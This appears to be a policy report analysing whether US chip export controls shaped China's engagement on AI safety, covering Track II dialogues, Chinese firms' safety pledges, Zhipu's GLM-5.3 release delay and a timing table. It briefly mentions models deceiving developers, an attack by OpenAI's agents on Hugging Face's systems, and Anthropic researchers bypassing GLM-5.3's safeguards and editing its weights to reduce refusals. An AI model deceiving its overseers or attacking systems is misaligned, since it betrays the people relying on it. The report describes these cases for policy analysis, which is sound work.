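The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China, the United States and other countries, produce bolder texts. Participants include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The group first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip controls, and called for coordinated global action on AI risks. In Beijing in March 2024, it proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators, as Siddiqui and colleagues recount.

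At a meeting in Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on verifying safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some models had shown signs of deceiving their developers, and called for developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them. The scientists did not object to the chip controls in any of the four statements, or make safety work depend on easing them. The United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the 2024 meeting, to the Entity List four months before the Shanghai meeting.

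These statements show that prominent Chinese scientists will endorse specific limits on frontier AI. They are much weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think, because the organisers mainly invite people who already worry about the risks of frontier AI. The signatures also do not bind the Chinese government, which did not join the intergovernmental statement in Seoul two months after the Beijing meeting.

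### A dialogue that does discuss chips

The National Committee on US-China Relations has run a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-US Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund. The dialogue's agenda included semiconductors in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each time the participants published a joint text.

The memorandum from the December 2023 round in Suzhou supports the self-reliance claim, stating that Washington's continuing restrictions and sanctions forced China to pursue technological autonomy in more and more fields. The memorandum from the October 2024 round in Washington includes a complaint that the United States was blocking exports of high-performance chips and chipmaking machines, but attributes it only to the Chinese side. The American participants may have been less willing to share responsibility for the wording, or the drafters may have wanted to separate facts from opinions.

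The eighth round met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, as Trump and Xi reached their truce in Busan. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026), the participants jointly wrote that the chip restrictions had "initially hindered" Chinese AI models, but that leading Chinese companies had responded with more research and better domestic chips. They proposed replacing broad restrictions with permits for chips whose uses do not affect national security, and creating a process for removing companies from control lists.

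The Chinese participants also described Beijing's 2025 rare earth measures as a response to American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, although Beijing had usually cited national security. Their account is evidence that people close to Chinese policy saw a link, but it does not show that the chip controls caused the measures, since the trade war was also under way.

On AI, the same text recommends government talks on comparable safety tests. It also recommends a high-level dialogue among leading AI companies and safety experts on loss of control, and says this dialogue should not be "subject to bilateral pressures". The participants asked for both looser chip controls and safety talks, but did not make either depend on the other.

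The makeup of the delegations helps explain the recommendations on chips. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association, and the American one included Paul Triolo, a prominent critic of the controls. A delegation of former Pentagon officials might not have signed the same text. But Xiao Qian of CISS takes part in both this dialogue and the one with Brookings, so whether a dialogue publishes anything about chips seems to depend more on its purpose than on who attends.

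### What participants say about the talks

Xiao gave the most direct account from the Chinese side of how American restrictions affect the talks. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, she said that dialogue becomes more difficult when more sanctions come out, "but we still keep working hard". She did not single out the chip controls or cite a discussion that failed because of them. She also blamed declining trust and technological competition, and said progress had been limited to some degree.

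The Americans describe similar difficulties. Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. Beran says "the fear of chokepoints, being held back" helps make AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss. These remarks fit the mistrust account, but neither Edelman nor Beran says a new chip rule made Chinese experts reject a safety proposal.

More recent accounts are more positive. Sacks attended several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, and heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" despite the dispute over export controls. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in talks on military AI, told KPBS that his Chinese counterparts now acknowledge that China is behind in some areas but consider AI too important not to discuss. He attributes this change to advancing technology and clearer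 risks, though advocates of pressure might welcome the admission that China is behind.

Steven Kelly and Mark Beall also travelled to Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit to discuss loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they say they argued in both cities that working together on such risks "is not a concession".

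The January 2025 webinar also bears on the official talks in Geneva, where American delegates said their Chinese counterparts had treated runaway AI as an academic worry. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the Chinese team, said he did not believe current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence. Dong said many Chinese start-ups concentrate on practical products because they need to earn money quickly. But Xiao said Chinese experts were fiercely debating the question and some scientists did expect artificial general intelligence. The Chinese delegates in Geneva may therefore have been sincerely expressing a common Chinese view.

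Ryan Hass, who leads Brookings' China centre, blames poor preparation for the failure of the Geneva meeting. He calls it "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Track II organisers have an interest in this explanation because they offer preparation.

### The nuclear statement as a test

Participants most often cite the Lima agreement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons as proof that Track II works. Shanahan says the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" among unofficial experts. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence who leads the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says only that the two teams had found they agreed on the principle and that the presidents then endorsed it.

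The dates support Kahl. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings reported that the teams had reached a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials who read the report would have known that a group of Chinese experts, including retired officers, could accept the idea.

The evidence for Shanahan's stronger claim is thin. It comes from people who took part in the talks or paid for them, who have reason to believe the talks mattered. CISS's own progress report from that same month, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), did not mention the nuclear principle. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese team, later credited Xi and Biden with the agreement and called Track II "an important supplementary channel" (Xiao and colleagues). But a Chinese scholar would be unwise to claim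 credit for something Xi had agreed to, so Sun's account does not refute Shanahan's.

Official diplomacy alone could also have produced the same result. The United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The unofficial Track II talks probably made the wording easier to agree on, but nobody has produced a draft that passed from them to the negotiators or named a Chinese official who relied on them.

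### Permission, secrecy and selection

Secrecy makes the talks possible, but outsiders must rely on what organisers choose to publish, and few organisers will announce that a meeting went badly. Some participants are not publicly named. CISS lists 17 members of its team, including two retired senior colonels and a director at CICIR, the think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, and then adds "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

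The people who attend are also self-selected, since someone who thinks dialogue with the other country is pointless will seldom spend a week on it. Sun and Xu Yanzi wrote in China-US Focus in June 2024 that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military specialists, and that few were technical experts or came from industry. Anthropic's part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks is an exception. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that if more engineers take part, they might reveal how to build dangerous systems or how capable their country's systems are.

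Chinese participants from state universities and institutes generally need their employer's approval to attend meetings abroad, and they know that colleagues and officials may later hear what they said. They may complain about chip controls, or avoid the subject, partly because of that audience. An American who hears the same point from five Chinese experts therefore cannot assume that they reached it independently.

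But because Chinese experts need approval to attend, their attendance is also evidence of Beijing's attitude. If the authorities had wanted to punish Washington for a chip rule, they could have kept their experts at home, much as they cut off military talks over Taiwan. They let the experts go to Munich in February 2024 and again in February 2025, soon after major new controls. This counts only weakly against a strict link between chip controls and dialogue, because Beijing gives up almost nothing by allowing unofficial talks and learns a good deal about American thinking from them. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says official talks are still needed because they show a "green light from the top in China".

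## Safety commitments by Chinese firms and institutes on the Entity List

Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework for its most advanced models. The US government added it to the Entity List eight months later, and Zhipu does not seem to have published the framework. The listing may not be the reason, since two unlisted Chinese companies that joined the same pledge had not published frameworks by the end of 2025 either. Zhipu also took its most notable safety step, delaying the release of a model's weights, 19 months after its listing.

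### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. China did not join the summit's intergovernmental statement. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what threshold it would consider them intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025.

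Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. The organisers had approached others, and Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by March 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models.

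In December 2024, the month Biden issued a broad package of chip controls, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). Singer finds the wording similar to the Seoul text and sometimes identical. Both sets of signatories promised to test their own models for dangerous flaws by attacking them, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up teams responsible for safety. But the Seoul text centres on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese one has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models.

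An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised the Chinese pledge. The alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations had formed a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expected the pledge to lead to binding rules too had good reason to sign, regardless of US chip controls.

### Zhipu's listing and its reply

BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. The rule (Federal Register, 2025) says that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It names no military project or customer and does not mention Zhipu's safety pledge. A committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a better safety record would be unlikely to get Zhipu off the list.

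In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, Zhipu said that the decision to add it to the Entity List lacked a factual basis and would not materially affect its business, since it had its own core technology. It also said it would remain active in AI globally, "adhering to the highest safety standards". Zhipu did not renounce the Seoul commitments, and METR still counted it as a signatory in December 2025.

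By then Zhipu was ten months late with its framework. The Paris deadline fell less than four weeks after the listing, but Zhipu had had eight months before the listing to write the framework. Zhipu's closest thing to a public explanation appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Asked whether it had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) controllable, Zhipu replied that it had an internal one but would "prefer not to release" it because its models had not yet reached that level. The Seoul framework, however, was supposed to cover current frontier models as well. Zhipu's answer, given to an American campaign group six months after the listing, does not mention the listing.

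Zhipu is not known to have published a framework since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks, none of them Chinese.

Such a framework might not have revealed much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, and the median score was about 18%. Many of the commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Still, outsiders can hold a company to what it has published, and the Seoul pledge was partly meant to make that possible.

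### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

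According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu arranged for selected security partners to evaluate GLM-5.3 during the delay. It also published the model's scores on two tests of hacking skill. On one of them, ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, the model scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor and 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhipu had trained the model to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended.

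This is the clearest case so far of a Chinese developer changing its conduct because of a frontier risk. The change was small, though, since Zhipu only postponed the release and the weights are now public. According to Inc. Russia, the company reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it cannot enforce that rule on people who run the model on their own computers. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers bypassed the safeguards with fairly simple techniques. They also altered the weights so that the model refused fewer requests but could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it competes with Zhipu and wants tighter chip controls, but the weakness is common to open models.

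Several motives could explain the delay. Policy analysts had warned in July that China might soon change its rules on open models (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Much of Zhipu's Chinese-language announcement dealt with safety, which suggests that the company had domestic readers in mind, perhaps including regulators. Investors may have mattered too. Zhipu had sold shares in Hong Kong in January and planned to list in Shanghai as well, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models. The company also sells subscriptions priced in dollars, and a good reputation abroad is still worth money because the Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to Zhipu, not what they may buy from it.

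Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Zhipu's launch page in a post warning that open models with such skills would make cyberattacks a much greater threat. A Chinese company that publishes evidence of dangerous capabilities gives its American rivals, and officials who favour tighter controls, something to cite. This could discourage any Chinese developer, including one that hopes to stay off the Entity List, from publishing test results.

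### The Beijing Academy and Huawei

The Beijing Academy of AI, a non-profit research institute, was not among the companies that made safety pledges at Seoul, but it had co-hosted the scientists' meeting on red lines two months earlier. The US added it to the Entity List on 25 March 2025 over alleged links to China's military industry. The accusation could be correct even if the academy's interest in safety was sincere.

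The listing did not end foreign scientists' contact with the academy. Yoshua Bengio, who had taken part in the 2024 meeting, spoke at the academy's annual conference in June 2025. But Bengio works in Canada, and an American university might have been more cautious about such contact.

Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than five years when it signed the Chinese commitments, so a listing does not stop a company from making safety promises at home. The Edge Malaysia describes Huawei as being at the centre of China's AI chip ambitions. Unlike Zhipu, Huawei gains from the controls as well as suffering from them, because every restriction on Nvidia gives Huawei's chips a larger market.

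Huawei has published technical reports on its Pangu models but no known framework for frontier risk. In September 2025 it presented a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had helped train to avoid harmful and politically sensitive answers. Chinese regulators enforce this kind of safety most strictly, but it has little to do with preventing loss of control over AI.

### Listed and unlisted organisations compared

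The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that is not on the Entity List, published the most detailed Chinese framework for frontier risk with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets a yellow line, meant as an early warning, and a red line for each of several dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Developers may release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If a model falls between the two lines, they should add safeguards and limit access, and if it crosses the red line, they should suspend development or release.

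The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines. In 2025 it found that none had crossed a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. It tested newer models in 2026. Concordia AI also runs a public platform that monitors the risks of leading models, and launched a second version on 19 July 2026. The company's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

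| Organisation | Entity List | Pledge or activity | Risk framework | Tests and reports published since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | January 2025 | Seoul, May 2024; Chinese commitments, December 2024 | None known | Model reports; hacking scores for GLM-5.3 |
| Beijing Academy of AI | March 2025 | Co-hosted scientists' dialogue, March 2024 | None known | Model reports |
| Huawei | May 2019 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | None known | Model reports |
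| MiniMax | Not listed | Seoul, by March 2025 | None by December 2025 | Model reports |
| 01.AI | Not listed | Seoul, by March 2025 | None by December 2025 | No dangerous-capability tests known |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | None known | Model reports, with safety tests of R1 in *Nature* |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not listed | Framework with Concordia AI, July 2025 | Yes | Dangerous-capability tests of many models, updated in 2026 |

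None of the companies in the table, listed or unlisted, has a known framework. The best comparison for Zhipu is with the other two Chinese signatories of the Seoul text, and all three missed the deadline. So did Inflection AI of the United States and Mistral AI of France, according to METR. Zhipu's failure can therefore be explained without the listing, though the listing may have removed any chance that the company would publish.

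Of the two institutes, the Shanghai laboratory, which is not on the Entity List, did much more on safety than the Beijing academy, which is. This is only one comparison, and the two differ in other ways. The laboratory published its framework only four months after the US listed the academy, so it had probably begun the work before the listing. The academy had not published a framework before it was listed either.

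BIS also chose its targets for specific reasons. It listed Zhipu for advanced AI research that it linked to the military, and MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) connected the listing to Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government. A company with close ties to the state may behave differently on safety whether or not it is listed.

Even a perfect comparison of listed and unlisted companies could show only the added effect of being listed, because the chip controls apply to all Chinese companies. If the controls as a whole had made every Chinese developer less open, the table would look much the same.

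### Research ties and conferences

MLex expected the listing to affect Zhipu's international cooperation. US export rules still allow much of that cooperation, since they do not cover published research or forbid meetings. But universities and societies may restrict more than the rules require because they fear breaking them by mistake.

The best-documented case followed Huawei's listing in May 2019, when the IEEE, a large US-based engineering society, barred Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. They could still submit papers and attend its conferences. Chinese scientists protested, and the society dropped the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

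Universities may ask academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to consult the list of controlled goods and technologies, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). A safety researcher with a choice of Chinese partners could reasonably avoid the paperwork by picking one who is not on any list. There is no public count of how often this happens.

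Bucknall and colleagues also report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers and kept that position. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they end before Washington added Zhipu and the Beijing academy to the Entity List and cover almost none of the period since the October 2022 rule.

In the known cases, contact has continued at conferences. For example, a researcher from a listed Chinese military university joined the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in Milan. But organisers publish only the names of people who attended, so their lists omit anyone kept away by a university lawyer or a visa officer.

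Outsiders can also do some safety work on open models without meeting the developer or involving it in the work. CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of its release in June 2026 and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks (CAISI). A month later, according to Zhipu, the American company Hugging Face used the same model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face's systems. Joint work would require Zhipu's cooperation, because outsiders cannot see how the company trained the model or what its own staff found before release.

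## Separating the effect of the controls from other causes

Since October 2022, Chinese officials have attended meetings on AI risk about as often after a tightening of the chip controls as at other times. Their attendance depended more on the diplomatic calendar and whether Washington wanted talks than on the controls. The controls seem to have had more effect on what Chinese officials said at the meetings, above all in Geneva in 2024, although other causes could explain part of that.

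### The 90 days after each decision

The table pairs the main US decisions on chips with what China did in the following 90 days. Attendance means that Chinese officials discussed AI risk with the US government or took part in one of the international AI summits. UN meetings, China's own conferences and unofficial dialogues do not count, because China takes part in them almost regardless of what the US does. Agreeing to a text means accepting a statement at one of the meetings that count. A change in conduct means that a Chinese developer publicly delayed or limited a model because of a frontier risk. "No" means no case is publicly known.

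| Date | US decision | Attended | Agreed to a text | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Tighter: first chip rule | No | No | No |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter: new chip thresholds | Yes: Bletchley, Woodside | Yes: Bletchley Declaration | No |
| 7 May 2024 | Tighter: fewer licences to supply Huawei | Yes: Geneva | No: stayed out of the Seoul statement | No |
| 2 December 2024 | Tighter: memory, equipment and 140 listings | Yes: Paris | Yes: Paris statement | No |
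| 15–16 January 2025 | Tighter: AI Diffusion Rule, factory checks, Zhipu listing | Yes: Paris | Yes: Paris statement | No |
| 25 March 2025 | Tighter: 80 listings | No | No | No |
| April–May 2025 | Tighter: halt to H20 sales, limits on chip-design software | No | No | No |
| 13 May 2025 | Looser: end of the AI Diffusion Rule | No | No | No |
| July 2025 | Looser: return of the H20 and the software | No | No | No |
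| 29 August 2025 | Tighter: equipment for foreign-owned plants in China | No | No | No |
| 29 September 2025 | Tighter: affiliates of listed companies | No | No | No |
| 30 October 2025 | Looser: agreement to suspend the affiliates rule | No | No | No |
| 13 January 2026 | Looser: case-by-case review for the H200 | Yes: New Delhi | Yes: New Delhi declaration | No |
| 31 May 2026 | Tighter: guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad | No | No | Yes: Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 |
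| 16 November 2026 | Tighter: remote access | Yes: Shenzhen | Unclear: an unwritten understanding | No, by early December |

China attended a meeting after five of the 11 tightenings of the controls and one of the four easings. It agreed to a text after three tightenings and one easing, excluding the unclear case in November 2026. China changed its conduct only once, after a tightening.

China attended slightly more often after tightenings, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the six windows with a meeting had been randomly distributed among the 15, at most one of the four windows after easings would have included a meeting 46% of the time (630 of 1,365 possible arrangements). Attendance after tightenings was also close to its usual rate, with a meeting in 45% of those windows, compared with about 47% of 90-day windows starting on a randomly chosen day between the first chip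 rule and the Shenzhen summit.

The pattern is much clearer when the entries are grouped by period. Four of the five tightenings under Biden had a meeting within 90 days. From March to October 2025, the Trump administration tightened the controls in four entries and loosened them in three, and none of the seven had a meeting within 90 days. In 2026, two of the three entries had one. Chinese attendance therefore followed the change of government in Washington more closely than it followed chip policy.

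### Why the count cannot settle the matter

The 15 entries amount to fewer than 15 separate tests. The Paris summit counts twice because it fell within 90 days of both the December 2024 and the January 2025 measures. Three of the four easings came in 2025, when Washington was not seeking talks, so China had little chance to respond by attending them.

The 90-day windows also leave out some of the most important events: the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, the Beijing summit of May 2026, and the New York and Washington meetings that September. With 180-day windows, the Beijing summit would be attributed to the H200 decision, and the September meetings to guidance that BIS described as a restatement of existing rules. If a September 2024 US rule on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools were included, the Lima agreement would count as a success after a tightening of controls.

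Governments had also planned many of the meetings before the chip decisions. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, four months before BIS tightened its thresholds, and India was confirmed as host a year before the New Delhi summit. Chinese attendance at a summit planned months earlier is therefore not necessarily a response to a recent chip rule.

Both governments also anticipated each other's moves. Washington warned Beijing that new chip rules were coming in October 2023, which gave Chinese leaders time to decide whether to go ahead with the Woodside summit. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that Beijing had been bracing for tougher curbs since the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls. If Beijing had already decided how to respond, its conduct in the days after 16 November would be weak evidence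 of the rule's effect.

American officials consider how Beijing will react when they choose what to restrict and when. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, says Trump had put off tougher chip limits. Asked before his trip about the divisions in his administration, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." If Washington imposes its harshest measures only when it expects Beijing to tolerate them, the controls will look less damaging in the record than they would be if it imposed them at random.

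The conduct column shows that timing can be misleading evidence of cause. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 in 2026, 75 days after the May guidance on chip sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, but its stated reason was the model's hacking skill, which was unrelated to those sales.

### What Beijing does when it wants to suspend talks

Since August 2022, Beijing has publicly cited Taiwan at least twice as its reason for suspending talks with Washington. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan that month, it cancelled several military exchanges and suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, crime and migration. On 17 July 2024, the Foreign Ministry said China had put off further talks on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan.

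Beijing is not known to have given the chip controls as its reason for suspending any dialogue. It reopened or started sensitive talks soon after major chip rules. Xi and Biden agreed to resume climate talks in Bali in November 2022, five weeks after the first rule. In November 2023, the two governments held rare talks on nuclear arms control, three weeks after BIS tightened its thresholds. KPBS notes that the presidents also agreed at Woodside that month to restore the military talks cut off over Taiwan.

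The dispute over Taiwan could also help explain why no second round of AI talks followed Geneva, since Beijing suspended arms control talks in protest over Taiwan two months later. But in August 2024 Beijing still listed another round of AI talks among planned exchanges, so it apparently did not extend the protest to AI, at least openly.

This comparison counts fairly strongly against strict linkage, because Beijing had suspended talks to punish Washington before but did not do so over chips. It usually answered chip controls with trade measures, such as limits on minerals. But there were few AI talks to suspend, since an official AI dialogue existed or was planned only from November 2023 until Biden left office and again from May 2026. Beijing also cares far more about Taiwan than about any chip rule, so the controls might have angered it, but not enough to make it break off talks. A government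 can also delay a meeting quietly, without giving a reason.

### China's dealings with other governments

There is little sign that China is willing to go further on frontier risk with countries that impose no chip controls, which suggests that the controls are not what has held it back. France has no chip controls comparable to the American or Dutch ones, but its joint declaration with China on AI governance in May 2024 set no limits on frontier models. Most members of WAICO do not restrict China's chip supply either, yet WAICO's founding agreement does not provide for testing frontier models or reporting accidents. China's most specific international arrangement on frontier risk is its incident channel with the United States, the country with the strictest controls.

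China has a practical reason to go further with Washington, since American companies build most of the models that could cause a serious accident. An incident channel with a country that has no frontier lab would seldom be used. The comparison therefore cannot show how far China would have gone with the United States without the controls, but it does show that not imposing chip controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching a specific agreement with Beijing.

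The Netherlands is a better comparison because it does restrict China, by barring ASML from selling its most advanced machines there. Beijing also objects to the Dutch government's intervention in September 2025 to take control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In June 2026, the Chinese embassy in The Hague told the Netherlands to "stop overstretching the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy in Netherlands expresses strong dissatisfaction over false allegations*. Chinese ministries use the same phrase about the American chip controls.

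Beijing kept talking to the Dutch anyway. Global Times' *MOFCOM urges the Netherlands to stabilize semiconductor supply chains* (2026) reported that the two countries' trade ministers held a regular committee meeting in Beijing in July and agreed to set up a committee of entrepreneurs. On 25 November, nine days after the American remote-access rule, the two foreign ministers issued a joint statement. According to Xinhua, it said that AI needed international cooperation, supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI, and welcomed further talks on AI development and safety. It also called the two countries' dialogue on export controls important. The statement covered both AI safety and export controls without making progress on one depend on the other. Elbalad, relaying a South China Morning Post report, adds that a Dutch court had ruled against Wingtech that month.

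China has endorsed such a text with the Dutch before. In February 2023, weeks after reports that the Netherlands would join the American controls, it endorsed a call for responsible use of military AI at a summit in The Hague. It did not endorse a more detailed successor in Seoul in September 2024. The Dutch had widened their controls a few days earlier, but the Seoul text was also more demanding.

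The Dutch case is moderate evidence against the idea that chip controls by themselves make China unwilling to engage. The evidence is only moderate because Beijing may blame Washington for the Dutch controls and be courting the Netherlands. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during his visit to China that his government was trying to stop a US bill that could further restrict ASML's sales there, according to Global Times' *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (2026). A friendly statement on AI was an easy way to encourage him, and it committed China to no specific limit on military AI.

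### Other causes of the changes since 2024

Washington's lack of interest explains most of the gap in official talks in 2025. Sullivan says so in his account of the transition, and the table shows no meeting after seven consecutive decisions, whether they tightened or loosened the controls. Some participants in unofficial dialogues told KPBS that Trump's administration was less engaged than earlier ones. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who takes part in such a dialogue, said the two governments needed to show leadership but that he saw "a vacuum". American interest remained limited even after official talks resumed. On the day he received Xi in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China could hardly have agreed with the United States on limits for frontier models that Trump did not want.

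The trade truce of October 2025 gave both governments a reason to avoid quarrels and a place to hold the AI dialogue, in the trade consultations. But it was more than six months old when Trump and Xi agreed to start the dialogue, so the truce alone cannot explain the timing. It was also partly tied to the chip controls, because Washington suspended the affiliates rule as part of the deal.

Chinese distrust of American proposals for restraint is older than the chip rule of October 2022. In 2020 Trump's first administration pressed China to join nuclear arms talks with Russia, and Beijing refused, saying that its arsenal was far smaller. Chinese officials could make the same argument about computing power, and would have some reason to do so even if Washington sold them every chip they wanted. When American AI companies called for a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, KPBS reported that the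 idea "did not go over well in China". But Amodei's essay calling for the slowdown also asked for tighter chip controls, so the reaction could reflect older distrust, anger about chips, or both.

Better Chinese models could have made Beijing more willing to talk for two reasons. First, Seth Center thinks they gave China confidence. Second, Beijing has more use for advice on testing dangerous systems than it had in 2024 if Chinese companies are about to build them. Center told WVIA that American warnings should be a "blinking warning" for Chinese companies, which he said were only a few months behind. Chinese models improved at the same time as Chinese researchers became more concerned about the risks, so we cannot tell from the public record which mattered more to Beijing.

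Alarm over Claude Mythos best explains the timing of the return to talks. Washington loosened its rules on the H200 in January 2026, but quiet discussions about an emergency channel started only after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times in May that the American attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". The leaders also needed something to announce at their May summit, but Trump had been planning a spring visit since Busan, well before anyone in his administration seemed interested in AI talks. The evidence that Beijing shared the alarm comes mostly from Americans, although CICIR also cited Mythos.

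### Geneva, September and November

American delegates said that complaints about export controls crowded out part of the discussion of AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Korea Times goes further than these first-hand accounts. It cites former Biden officials as saying that the Chinese side tied progress on AI safety to the unwinding of the controls, which would be linkage in the strict sense. But the article does not name the officials or describe a specific demand, and the officials had an incentive to portray Beijing as unreasonable. Six months later, Xi agreed to the nuclear statement in Lima without any relief on chips. If the Chinese side did set a condition in Geneva, Beijing soon made an exception for a statement that required little of it.

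The Geneva talks are moderate evidence for mistrust and weak evidence for linkage. They are also evidence against the claim that the controls had no effect, unless the Chinese delegates would have avoided the subject some other way. The delegates might have done so, because many Chinese experts at the time doubted that artificial general intelligence was near.

In September 2026, China accepted a dialogue and an incident channel while most of the controls remained in place. Roytburg reported that, according to Bessent, the United States had proposed the channel. Beijing's acceptance of an American safety proposal is evidence against mistrust, but it is weaker evidence than if the idea had been wholly American, because Xi had seemed to want such a channel in 2023.

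The reports conflict on whether chips mattered that week. Roytburg wrote on 24 September that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests, without giving a source, whereas Jamieson Greer said nobody had raised them in the AI talks. Both reports could be true if Xi made the request privately or his officials made it elsewhere. Paul Triolo told The Korea Times that Beijing had probably sought assurances that week against new controls. Washington could have secretly promised this in return for the AI dialogue, in which case a new rule should have led Beijing to pull back.

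The November rule tested that possibility within two months. Three days after the rule came out, Xi still met Trump, asked for closer coordination on AI risk and, by Bessent's account, accepted the principle of human involvement in military AI. Bessent said the two countries' competition had "nothing to do with" that principle, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is strong evidence that Beijing did not make attendance depend on chips, but only modest evidence that it would agree to a written text under the same conditions, because neither government has published one.

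The summit also differed from an ordinary round of talks. Xi was hosting APEC and could not snub Trump without spoiling his own event. He may also have seen Trump as an ally against the officials who wanted tighter rules. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports Alicia Garcia Herrero's view that divisions in the administration were driving the new curbs, which gave Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with the president. If she is right, the rule made Xi friendlier because he wanted to prevent the next one. But we would expect nearly the same behaviour from the truce alone.

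The round of AI talks due in November would have been a clearer test of the controls' effect, because Beijing could have cancelled it without giving up much, but no public account of it had appeared by early December. The farm-trade talks held in November are a poor substitute, because farm trade is a less difficult subject. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chips.

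### How the five accounts hold up

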